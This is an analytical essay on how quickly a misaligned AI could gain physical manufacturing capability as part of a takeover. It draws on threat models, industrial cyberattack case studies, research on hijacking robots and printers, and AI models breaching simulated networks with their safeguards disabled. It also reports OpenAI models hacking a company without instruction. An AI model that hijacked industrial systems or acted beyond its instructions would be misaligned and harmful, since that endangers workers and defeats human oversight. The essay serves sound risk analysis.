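# How quickly a hostile AI could turn real-world manufacturing to its own ends

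## Why physical capability matters, and how things get made

In a hypothetical AI takeover, AI systems gain control of human affairs and people cannot win it back. The worry usually centres on misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A hostile AI is a misaligned one that acts on those goals against people's interests. The AI systems of 2026 are programs running on chips in data centres. They write, calculate, operate other software and persuade people. To make a physical object, such a system would also need a machine outside the data centre that accepts its commands, or a person who works on its behalf, knowingly or not. How quickly it could produce a useful quantity of goods depends on factories as much as on AI.

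### The argument that takeover needs physical means

The computing power used to train a large AI model can later run a great many copies of it. If each copy had the skills of a capable professional, together they could earn money, do research and recruit human helpers. But they would still depend on servers that people can switch off. So, the argument goes, AI systems trying to take control would need sites of their own, safe from shutdown, where they could keep computers running and build robots and military equipment until they could overpower everyone else.

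*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note on how fast robots might build more robots, says that "many routes to AI takeover go via AI controlling new physical infrastructure". If that is right, faster industrial growth means a takeover could succeed sooner, other things being equal. Forethought describes the note as rough and says it has only limited confidence in its methods.

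Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked whether an AI could wipe out humanity. RAND's Michael Vermeer wrote in Scientific American in May 2025 that it would need four things: extinction as an objective, control over key physical systems such as the means of launching nuclear weapons, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

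Physical production figures much less in the mainstream account of the risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They list seven capabilities relevant to it:

- acting autonomously towards goals
- deception
- inferring what people believe and intend
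- awareness of its own situation
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- replicating and adapting without help

None of the seven involves making or moving objects. The authors call the list non-exhaustive, so the omission doesn't show that physical capability is unnecessary. Even replication, as they describe it, means copying code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) onto new hardware, and people build, house and power that hardware. They also list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence.

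Bengio and colleagues address the physical world when they discuss deployment, where they single out how critical the surrounding systems are, how an AI can affect the world, and what it has permission to do. This matters for factories because an AI that a company has already put in charge of plant equipment doesn't need to break in to control it.

A takeover may not require manufacturing anything. An AI might succeed by persuading enough people or commandeering enough existing machines. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, compare the world's robots, cars and drones to the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be an AI, and they warn that millions of these machines may one day be a single software update away from hostile control. Their scenarios cover the damage such machines could do but do not involve production.

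At the other extreme, an AI that killed everyone would also lose the people who run its power stations. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, makes this case in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy Lee, and treats independence from human labour as a requirement for extinction. How much physical capability an AI needs therefore depends on the kind of takeover.

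### Four levels of physical capability

The lowest level is **disruption**, which means stopping or damaging what others have built. The pipeline or power station already exists, and one valve in the wrong position may be enough to halt it. The attacker spends nearly all the time gaining access. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models, working in an isolated laboratory, moved industrial equipment within minutes.

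**One-off supply** means obtaining a limited quantity of manufactured objects or materials. An AI can do this without its own factory by buying from stock or ordering from a contract manufacturer, a company that makes goods to other companies' designs. It might also use a cloud lab, a laboratory where automated instruments run experiments that customers specify over the internet. The AI would wait roughly as long as any other customer for the supplier to reach its order, make the goods and ship them, and someone would have to take delivery.

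**Sustained production** means continuing to make a product, which requires an ongoing supply of materials, parts, energy and repairs. A single good batch proves little about this, because materials run out and tools wear out. The two delays that matter most at the start are retooling and ramp-up. Retooling is changing a plant's tooling, equipment and layout to make a different product. Ramp-up is the period between the first unit and steady output at the planned rate. After that, whichever input arrives most slowly limits output.

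**Self-sufficiency** is the point at which AI and its machines can maintain and multiply themselves with no human labour. Cotra calls this "self-sufficient AI" and includes the mines, chip plants and power stations as well as the robots. A robot that assembles copies of itself from bought parts would fall well short. Forethought pictures a set of factories that can reproduce as a whole, by making parts for machines that make parts for further machines. It expects that no single machine would reproduce itself. The natural measure of speed is then the doubling time, or how long a quantity such as robots or industrial capital takes to double. Forethought's tentative starting figure is about a year.

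These levels call for different evidence, and an answer for one does not carry over to another. One writer may say that an AI could act on the physical world in minutes and another that it would take decades, and both may be right if the first means disruption and the second means self-sufficiency. An AI also does not have to reach the levels in sequence. It could place an order with a machine shop without being able to break into a plant.

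### How a kettle gets made

An electric kettle shows what it takes to turn a design into a supply of goods. It begins as a set of computer drawings and a parts list. The engineers design it with the factory in mind, keeping the plastic walls even in thickness so that the body cools without warping, and tapering them slightly so that the body slides out of its mould.

The materials come from other industries. Plastic arrives as pellets from a chemical plant, and steel for the heating plate arrives as sheet or coil. Turning them into kettle parts requires tooling, which is the moulds, dies, fixtures and grippers that fit general machines to one product. The tooling for the kettle body is a heavy steel mould with a cavity in the body's shape and channels for cooling water. A toolmaker cuts the mould, tests it, and corrects the steel to fix defects in the first bodies, such as a sink mark or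 a bad seam. This commonly takes weeks or months.

The moulding machine is general-purpose. It melts pellets, forces the melt into the closed mould under high pressure, lets it cool and pushes out a finished body, perhaps one a minute. With a different mould, the same machine makes bucket lids. Next to it, a press with its own dies stamps out the heating plate.

Each machine has a controller, a rugged computer that reads sensors for temperature, pressure and position and switches heaters, valves and motors in response. The controllers, the operators' screens and the supervising computers together form the plant's industrial control system. Some protections don't depend on software. For example, a relief valve opens when pressure overcomes the force of a spring, regardless of the program on the controller.

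To assemble the kettles, the factory depends on other companies. The switch that cuts the power when the water boils typically comes from a specialist company, the cord from another, and the carton from a third, and each of those firms has suppliers too. If the switches fail to arrive, the line stops and kettle bodies pile up. Finished kettles go through electrical safety tests, and engineers boil sample kettles repeatedly to see what wears out.

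Between all these stages, people load material, change moulds, clear jams, replace worn parts and judge whether a flaw matters. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is not written down. Lee gives the example of chip plants in Taiwan, where thousands of people each know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

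An AI with full control of the kettle company's computers, and nothing else, would have a very uneven reach across these stages.

| Stage | What software alone can change | What still needs objects moved or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Shapes, dimensions, parts list | Prototypes, to find out whether the design works |
| Materials | Orders, quantities, delivery dates | Pellets and steel, which must arrive and go into the machines |
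| Tooling | The mould's design and the program that cuts it | The steel mould: cutting, fitting, trial and correction |
| Machines | Speed, temperature and pressure, within the hardware's limits | Any change of process, and every worn component |
| Controllers | Programs and settings | Sensors, wiring and mechanical safety devices |
| Suppliers | Choice of firm, specifications, payment | The bought-in parts themselves |
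| Testing | Test plans and the analysis of results | Test rigs and sample products |
| Staff | Instructions and schedules | The handling, fitting and repair that people do by hand |

Such an AI could redesign the kettle in an afternoon or stop the factory, but it could not make electric motors there. The factory has no equipment for winding copper wire, and the moulding machine can't do that job, whatever file it is sent.

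The split also limits how much time intelligence alone can save. Suppose a change of product takes 20 weeks, with 5 spent on design, planning and purchasing and 15 on cutting steel, shipping, fitting and trials. An AI that reduced the 5 weeks to nothing would save only a quarter of the total. Better planning also shortens the physical work, because fewer trial moulds fail and fewer crews wait for parts. Forethought expects AI guidance to make manual workers and whole firms considerably more productive before robots replace anyone. AI can therefore shorten the 15 weeks too, but only by making better use of the machines and workers available.

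### Fixed lines and flexible machines

How much software can do also depends on the kind of machinery. A car body line is the standard example of fixed automation, which is equipment built to make one product, or a planned family of products, very fast. Presses stamp the panels between dies that can weigh many tonnes. Conveyors carry the panels from station to station, clamps hold them exactly in place, and robots weld them together. A busy line finishes a body about every minute.

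The robots on that line can be reprogrammed, but the clamps, grippers, dies and conveyor spacing around them fit particular car bodies. A robot with a new program but the old clamps would weld in the wrong place or hit something. An intruder who controlled the software could stop the line, make it run badly or let it go on producing cars, but would have to retool it to make anything else.

Software controls much more of what flexible machines do. A computer-controlled cutting machine carves a block of metal along paths set by a program, so a new program is enough to make a new part if the right metal, cutters and clamps are at hand. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer and needs no mould. A robot arm can repeat any movement within its reach, once somebody has fitted a suitable gripper and arranged for parts to arrive where the arm can pick them up.

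This freedom makes production slower. Say that a 3D printer needs ten hours for a kettle body and a moulding machine needs one minute. For ten bodies the printer is clearly better, since nobody has to make a mould. For 100,000 bodies the moulding machine needs about 70 days of continuous running, while printing takes a million machine-hours, or 114 printers working day and night for a year. The kettle bodies would still need switches, heating plates and cords. Motors, batteries and chips likewise come from specialised plants with fixed equipment. Flexible machines therefore make one-off items much easier to get for an AI that can send files and pay bills, but they help far less with sustained production.

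General-purpose robots could in principle close the gap by doing the carrying, fitting and repairing that people now do. Lee argues that, at present, a simpler robot is usually cheaper and more durable and can do 90% of a task, as long as a person sets the box of parts down next to it. Cotra similarly describes almost fully automated factories where someone still picks things up and puts them down. They disagree about how long this arrangement will last. A more radical possibility is molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has built. The proposed machines, themselves of molecular size, would build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely, making most of the kettle factory unnecessary.

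### The public record so far

As of early December 2026, no AI is publicly known to have taken over a factory and produced anything with it. The Booz Allen models moved equipment in a laboratory set up for the purpose, but they made nothing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), OpenAI models hacked another company in July without being instructed to. The hack involved no industrial machinery.

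The evidence on speed is indirect. Human attackers have broken into industrial plants, but generally to steal, extort or damage, so we can learn something about access from their attacks but little about production. Companies have converted factories quickly, but with the cooperation of owners, workers and often governments. A hostile AI might plan better than these attackers or companies, but it would have to do without most of that help or obtain it by deception.

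## What intruders have done to factories through their networks

Attackers have been breaking into industrial plants through computer networks for more than fifteen years. Six of the best-known cases, from Iran's uranium centrifuges to Jaguar Land Rover's car plants, give a rough idea of what someone with network access alone can do to a factory and how long recovery takes. The evidence is patchy because companies that answer to shareholders publish dates and costs, while governments and attackers make claims that outsiders often can't check.

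### Attacks that broke equipment

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is the standard example of a cyberattack that caused physical damage. It targeted the fast-spinning centrifuges that Iran uses to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. Many of them failed, and for a long time the staff did not know why. In December 2010, Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the previous winter, a little over a tenth of those installed. They inferred this from international inspectors' counts because neither Iran nor the attackers published a figure.

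Iran replaced the damaged machines within months, and its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the evidence for any serious delay to the Iranian programme was weak. Even the best-known attack on industry, which probably had a state's resources behind it, seems to have destroyed some machines and delayed a well-stocked plant by months.

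Less is known about the German case. In its annual report for 2014, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described an attack on an unnamed steelworks. According to *ICS CPPE case Study 2 German Steelworks Facility*, the intruders knew industrial control systems well enough to make several components fail, and the works lost control of a blast furnace. De Tomas Colatin writes in *Steel mill in Germany (2014)* that the failures prevented anyone from shutting the furnace down. A post by the IET, an engineering institution, titled *hack targets industrial plant causing massive damage*, reports instead that the attackers forced an unscheduled shutdown. The BSI wrote that the furnace could not be shut down in a controlled way, which is compatible with both accounts.

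The cyberattack on a German steel mill caused "massive damage" but no reported injuries, according to PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage*. The German government never disclosed the extent of the damage, as De Tomas Colatin notes, and there are no public figures for the stoppage, the repair or the cost. The case therefore shows that an intruder can wreck heavy equipment, but not how quickly a steelworks recovers. In 2014, *ICS CPPE case Study 2 German Steelworks Facility* counted only one other public example of such damage.

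Accounts of the June 2022 attack on Iran's Khuzestan Steel conflict. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had hit three Iranian steel companies, and released a video in which a machine on Khuzestan's production line appears to malfunction and start a large fire. The company announced that it had to stop work because of technical problems following cyberattacks, but its chief executive then said staff had prevented any structural damage to the production lines. An Iranian news channel reported that the plant had been idle because of a power cut. The Associated Press carried all of these versions, and public evidence has not settled which is right. There is no reliable figure for the length of the stoppage or its cost.

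### Attacks that only stopped production

In the 2017 attack known as Triton, intruders tampered with a refinery's safety system, which is separate from the ordinary controls and shuts the process down when conditions become dangerous. Press reports place the refinery in Saudi Arabia. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Russian government researcher over the attack. It said the intruders wanted to be able to cause physical damage, but their tampering twice produced a fault that made the safety system shut the refinery down. The refinery later restarted, though public accounts don't make clear how long the stoppages lasted or what they cost.

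Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, was much more open about the attack that affected its computers worldwide on 19 March 2019. By its own account, most of its business areas kept production close to normal, with a great deal of manual work. The exception was Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shaped profiles. It was running at 60% of capacity six days after the attack and at 70–80% a day later, according to AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*. One of its units, Building Systems, was still almost at a standstill.

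Two days later, Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) reported that four of the five business areas were running at normal speed, though still with manual workarounds. Recovering the computers took longer because staff and outside specialists had to check, clean and restore every PC and server in the company. Hydro estimated the damage from the first full week at 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost margins and volumes at Extruded Solutions. Its later estimate for all of 2019, in the earnings release reproduced by Hydro, was 650–750 million, so nearly half of the loss came in that first week.

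Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had a much longer stoppage. After intruders got into its systems at the end of August 2025, the British carmaker first responded by shutting down all its systems worldwide, as JLR (2025) told investors that November. Manufacturing did not begin to restart until 8 October, about five weeks later. The three British factories make about 1,000 cars a day in total, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. If they work five days a week, roughly 25,000 cars were not made on time.

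The restart had to follow the flow of parts. JLR (2025) announced the day before that engine and battery assembly would restart first, along with the presses that stamp body panels, the body and paint shops at Solihull, and the logistics centre that sends parts to plants abroad. The car lines at Solihull and at Nitra in Slovakia would follow later that week. Halewood, near Liverpool, still had no restart date. Suppliers needed money before they could deliver, so JLR had been paying old invoices through a manual system and now offered its most critical suppliers most of the cash shortly after each order.

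By 14 November JLR reported that production was back to normal, about ten weeks after the shutdown. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, had thought full recovery might take until January 2026, based on how long JLR took to restart after the first Covid lockdown. Sales took longer to recover. Wholesale volumes for October to December were 43.3% lower than a year before, which JLR (2026) attributed partly to the stoppage and the time needed to ship new cars around the world. They rose 61.1% in the following quarter. JLR (2026) also blamed American tariffs, the Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models for the year's fall, so we can't attribute all of it to the attack.

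JLR booked £196 million of direct costs from the attack in the quarter to September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6–2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The Centre called it the most economically damaging cyber event ever to hit the UK. Vehicle manufacturing fell 28.6% in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP, according to Britain's statistics office, the ONS. Some of that fall came from restructuring at commercial vehicle plants.

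Nobody has publicly shown that the intruders reached any machine on a JLR production line. The Cyber Monitoring Centre said it did not know the state of the plants' control systems. A modern car plant needs its office computers to order parts, send them to the right place and register finished cars, so without them the assembly line stops even if its machines are undamaged.

| Incident | Physical effect | Stoppage and recovery | Published cost |
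|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (Stuxnet, found 2010) | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced, by outside estimate | Replacements within months; total output kept rising | None |
| German steelworks (reported 2014) | Blast furnace out of control, "massive damage" | Undisclosed | None |
| Refinery, reportedly Saudi (Triton, 2017) | Two emergency shutdowns | Restarted; length unclear | None |
| Norsk Hydro (2019) | Output down, mainly in one of five business areas | 70–80% of output in most of that area after a week; manual work elsewhere | NOK 650–750 million |
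| Khuzestan Steel, Iran (2022) | Disputed: fire on video, company denied structural damage | Disputed | None |
| Jaguar Land Rover (2025) | Car production stopped | About five weeks to first restart, about ten to normal | £196 million to JLR in one quarter; about £1.9 billion to the UK |

The attacks on Hydro and JLR, which have the largest published costs, broke no equipment as far as anyone has reported. Both companies relied on people to restore production. Hydro's workers ran plants by hand, and JLR's restarted operations in a set order. The JLR case is a worrying precedent if an AI's only aim is disruption, because a purely digital attack on one company led to weeks of lost output, though stopping a line doesn't give an attacker any goods.

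### Stopping a plant and redirecting it

None of the six attacks made a plant produce anything its owners had not planned, and no other public case of this is known. In the closest case, the security company Radiflow reported in 2018 that it had found cryptocurrency-mining software on the control network of a European water utility. The pumps kept working as usual, and what the intruders gained came from the utility's computers, which can run any calculation without being modified.

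JLR says it used the time while its lines were idle to speed up preparations for electric models, including work to get the Halewood plant ready for them. A hacked factory did therefore move closer to making a new product, but this was the work of its owners, who had their own staff on site and an £18 billion, five-year investment programme already under way.

Redirecting a plant is harder than stopping it, partly because a saboteur needs any one operation to fail, while making a product can require all of them to work. Suppose a product takes 100 operations, each works 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the product. Only 37% of the products would come out right (0.99^100). To reach 90%, each operation would have to work about 99.9% of the time. Factories reach that level by finding and correcting faults one at a time as they ramp up production.

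Making a different product would also require retooling the line and getting new materials, since the stock in the building suits the current product. An intruder could order materials in the company's name, but workers would still have to unload them and take them to the machines, and would have reason to ask what they were for.

Another obstacle is the interlock, a device that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, unless certain conditions hold, such as a guard door being shut. Engineers set up interlocks for the plant's intended process, so a different process is likely to trip some of them. The result could resemble the Triton attack, in which the intruders knew the refinery's safety equipment well enough to interfere with it but caused an emergency shutdown.

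An intruder would also have to deal with the workforce. Stuxnet could keep damaging centrifuges for months because, to the staff at Natanz, the plant seemed to be doing its ordinary job badly. If a car plant began making something other than cars, everyone working there would notice on the first day, and they could cut the power or go home. They might cooperate if they believed the change came from management, but then the intruder would depend on deceiving people as well as controlling machines.

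The gap is narrower in plants that routinely switch products from the control room. A paper mill, for example, makes several grades of paper on the same equipment by changing the settings and raw material. Someone who controlled such a plant could in principle change what it made, but only within the range its builders allowed for and only while the right material kept arriving.

One objection is that all of this evidence comes from attackers who did not want to make anything. The public record contains no failed attempts to redirect a factory, so the lack of successes may only reflect a lack of attempts. A success might also have gone unreported, because companies rarely publicise intrusions unless the law or a visible stoppage forces them to.

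This objection is mostly right. Six incidents, chosen because they became famous, can't establish that redirecting a plant is impossible. Counterfeiters do want manufactured goods and have money to spend, yet they have not turned to hacking factories. That might be mildly informative, but they can usually pay a willing factory, so they have little reason to try.

JLR's recovery is useful evidence whatever the attackers wanted. Its managers had every reason to hurry, and they had legal authority over the plants, the right tooling, trained workers and a product they already knew how to build. They still needed about five weeks to begin production again and ten to get back to normal. An intruder trying to make something new would start with far less. However, JLR spent some of that time making sure its systems were safe to switch back on, which an intruder wouldn't need to do, so five weeks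 shouldn't be treated as a minimum for a hostile takeover of a plant. The case does show that production depends on suppliers, payments and transport, which control of the factory floor doesn't provide.

### Robots, 3D printers and humanoids

The argument from tooling is weaker for flexible machines, which can do a new job from a new program. Most of the evidence on these machines comes from laboratories. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Davide Quarta and colleagues tested a commercial robot arm of a kind common in factories. They found that an intruder could spoil the parts it worked on by making its movements slightly inaccurate. An intruder could also damage the arm or give the operator a false picture of its state, which is dangerous for anyone nearby.

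In the same year, Sofia Belikovetsky and colleagues published *dr0wned*, an experiment in which they sabotaged a 3D-printed propeller for a small drone. The sabotage was not visible from outside, but the propeller broke after less than two minutes in the air and the drone crashed. An ordinary propeller from the same printer flew for longer without trouble.

Both teams studied sabotage, but sabotaging a printer is nearly the same act as using it to make something new, because the printer builds whatever its file describes. An intruder who can make it print a weak propeller can presumably make it print a bracket. This makes printers the clearest exception to the rule that network access gives no control over the product.

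A hijacked printer is a small exception, because it can only make objects that fit inside its chamber, from whatever material is already loaded. Someone must take the object out, and metal parts usually need heat treatment and machining before they can be used. The printer could therefore be a one-off source at best, and only if nobody in the workshop asked why it was running.

Humanoid robots could give an intruder the hands that a hijacked factory lacks. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, regularly sent data about itself to outside servers without notifying its user. They argued that such a robot could be used for spying or as a base for attacks on other computers. Separately, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that they could take complete control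 of several Unitree models, and warned that one compromised robot could compromise others nearby.

That last finding lends some support to RAND's worry about whole fleets of machines being hijacked at once. But neither group had a hijacked robot do any useful work, and the G1 is small and runs for only about two hours on a charge. An intruder who takes over a humanoid gains only the abilities it already has, which in 2026 fall well short of a maintenance worker's.

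### Whether AI has changed the speed or the damage

People planned and carried out all six attacks, but by late 2026 attackers were handing much of the work to AI. The FBI described a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). ARTEX is a hacking tool that looks for weaknesses in computer systems and helps to exploit them with little human involvement. According to the FBI, various groups have used it since at least August 2026 against organisations in manufacturing, energy, semiconductors and other sectors (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Skinner reports breached systems and stolen data, but no stopped factories or broken machines.

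Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which had become faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper to carry out. But none of the weaknesses involved were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though officials conceded that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

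In its yearly threat assessment, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If that holds, the next few years will bring more stoppages like JLR's and few attempts by intruders to make anything with the factories they break into. But the judgement is about people who use AI and does not cover an AI with goals of its own, which is the case that matters for a takeover.

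Tests suggest that such an AI would get further into a company's network than earlier models could. In April 2026, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model completed an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network for the first time. By December two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better protected simulated network, without human help. AISI had not deliberately built a way in, so the models had to find their own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they succeeded in every completed run, whereas an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

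This test has two limits as evidence about factories. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would not behave in the same way. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also describes Zero Energy as a simulated enterprise network, and entering one is not the same as running a plant. The second limit matters less for disruption, since losing its company-wide systems was enough to stop JLR. The NCSC's chief expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

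AI has already made attacks faster, but on the public evidence it hasn't yet changed their physical effect. There is reason to expect speed to change without the effect changing, because software can accelerate preparation and access, which used to take up most of an attacker's time, while recovery consists of checking equipment, restarting plants in order and getting parts moving again. If an attacker's preparation shrank from six weeks to a day, a plant in JLR's position would still need ten weeks to recover.

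Scale could matter more than speed. JLR recovered with the help of outside specialists, emergency bank facilities and a £1.5 billion loan guaranteed by the British government. If fifty manufacturers were in the same trouble at once, they would have to share the specialists and perhaps the guarantees, so they might recover more slowly than companies attacked alone. No attack on that scale has tested this. Defenders also benefit from AI, which Horne credits with helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever.

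Constantin reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI-driven attacks automatically and to have a person approve payments. Automatic containment makes sense against an attacker that moves faster than people can react. But containment can itself stop a manufacturer's production, as happened when JLR switched off its own systems.

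## How long it takes to change what a factory makes

Jaguar Land Rover needed about five weeks to restart lines that already had the right tooling and a trained workforce. Switching to a different product takes longer because part of the plant also has to change. There are no hostile conversions to study, so the best evidence comes from conversions that owners wanted and paid for, with help that a hostile AI would mostly lack.

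Starting production of something new can take weeks or years. In 2020 General Motors shipped its first ventilators four weeks after teaming up with the company that designed them. In the 1940s Ford took about three years to bring its Willow Run bomber plant from bare ground to peak output. The size of the projects explains part of the gap, and much of the rest comes from how new the work was to the people doing it.

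### The stages of a conversion

A conversion begins with designing the new product. A toolmaker can't cut a mould or a die until engineers have settled the shape of the part, and each later change may mean cutting the steel again. Companies often leave this stage out when they say how long a conversion took. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) gives 8 to 10 months for the change from petrol to electric vehicles at Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky. But Ford's chief executive said in February 2024 that a small team had already spent two years on the low-cost electric design the plant will use.

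Crews then clear the old line. In a car plant, they remove conveyors, robots and clamps, and often break up the concrete pits beneath them. The work is heavy but simple, and it can begin before final assembly ends, because the areas that make small parts finish first.

Meanwhile, the company orders new equipment. Robot arms and standard cutting machines may arrive within weeks or a few months. Large presses and special assembly machines can take a year or more because they are built to order. Buyers therefore try to order them while the old line is still running. When the machines arrive, technicians bolt them down, align them, connect power and data cables, and test each machine alone and then with its neighbours. Ordering and installing equipment usually takes longer than any other step before the first unit is made.

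The parts need approval too. A supplier makes samples on the tools it will use for full production, and the customer measures and tests the samples. If one fails, somebody corrects the tool and tries again. Thousands of parts can go through this process at the same time, so the total wait depends on the slowest one. New staff could also train while the builders finish, because Denain and Rivière think that most jobs in a robot factory need no advanced skills.

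Ramp-up is usually the longest stage. A new line makes a few units, stops, and starts again after a repair. Fixing one fault exposes the next, because nobody can see how a station behaves at full speed until parts reach it that fast. Output therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then level near the planned rate.

Denain and Rivière estimate that a full assembly retool in the United States takes 6 to 10 months between clearing the line and making the first units. A completely new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, but usually 10 to 12 months in China, and sometimes as little as 6 to 9. Converting an old plant therefore saves a lot of time in America but hardly any in China. These figures don't include the ramp-up after production starts.

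### Tesla's Fremont plant in 2026

The best-documented recent case is Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, where the company replaced its Model S and Model X car lines with one for Optimus, its humanoid robot. This was a bigger change than most, since a car plant usually retools to make another car.

In January 2026, Tesla announced the end of the two models, according to the Russian news report *«Конец эпохи»* (Dexter, 2026). Chief executive Elon Musk had already delayed the start of the robot line in October 2025, to some time before the end of 2026, according to the investment platform Longport. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives the line's design capacity as a million robots a year.

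Musk described the work on an April earnings call (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). Crews had already started dismantling the old line, beginning with the areas that made the smallest parts. They would remove final assembly in May, after the last cars were built. Musk said that dismantling a line of that size takes "at least a few months" and that installing, wiring and testing a new one takes several more. He called finishing the whole change in four months "insanely fast" and doubted that any other company had done it. On that schedule, the robot line would start in late July or August.

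Tesla's last Model S and Model X cars came off the Fremont line in early May. Clearing the assembly line then took 46 days, by Tesla's account. 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 11 July, describes heavy machinery breaking up concrete pits and workers laying steel reinforcement for what would replace them. The whole job probably took longer, because the 46 days don't seem to include the dismantling that Musk described in April.

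Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), which covers events into July, still listed the Optimus line as "Construction". Workers were installing equipment, and the company expected production "soon". Tesla announced the start of production on 21 October, about five and a half months after the last cars. The conversion took at least six months from the first dismantling, which is at the fast end of Epoch AI's range for American car plants.

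Some reports suggest that production started earlier. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites the technology publication The Information as reporting that Tesla made a few dozen robots a week during small-batch testing in the second quarter, and several hundred a week in August. It isn't clear how many of the August robots came off the new line. Managers were still aiming to have a continuous automated line by the end of the year, so much of the assembly was probably manual. Tesla could therefore make a few robots before the conversion and a few hundred a week partway through it. Its October announcement referred to production on the high-volume line.

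Tesla's third-quarter report left the capacity column for its Optimus humanoid robot blank and gave no figures for output or orders, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the report described the production line as in "Early Ramp" and gave no production target. Musk told investors that the "vast majority" of the line was in place and that reaching the full rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (both quoted in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, Owens, 2026).

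The full rate is about 20,000 robots a week. If "several hundred" in August meant 500, Tesla was at 2.5% of that rate. To reach 20,000 by October 2027, it would have to double its output more than five times, or about once every eleven weeks for over a year.

Musk blames the number of new parts. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and production will move only as fast as "the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part". If one part in a thousand gives serious trouble, there are ten that could each hold up every robot. On its second-quarter call, Tesla (2026) told investors that Optimus would be its hardest product to scale. Carmakers can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, even for electric cars, but Optimus had no such supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself.

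The early problems fit this explanation. In September Lambert described misaligned parts on the assembly line, suppliers who couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes, and hands that broke. A month later a Tesla engineer called the hand one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said that custom gears still raised reliability concerns, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and still survive constant wear. Musk also wants to be sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

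The design isn't final either. The robots Tesla was making in September were not the version it intends to sell, which has to meet stricter durability standards. Tesla has installed most of a line for a million robots a year while parts of the robot are still changing. This saves time if the remaining changes are small, but if they are large, Tesla will have to replace some of the new tooling before it has been used much.

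Musk expects the first deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027, about 20 months after the last Model S and X. That date depends on more than manufacturing, because his list of unfinished work also includes the robot's AI. It may also slip. Wayt notes in *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call* that Musk's projections are usually wildly optimistic and that the April call was an exception. Nearly all public information about the conversion comes from Tesla or Musk, so it seems safer to treat his dates as the early end of the likely range.

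### Bombers and ventilators

Ford built Willow Run as a new factory on farmland near Detroit. Its engineers, toolmakers and managers knew cars and had to learn to make the B-24, a four-engined bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had designed and was already building in San Diego. Ford broke ground in April 1941 and finished its first bomber about 17 months later, in September 1942. It had completed only 56 by the end of that year. Output peaked in 1944 at more than 400 a month, nearly one for every hour the plant worked.

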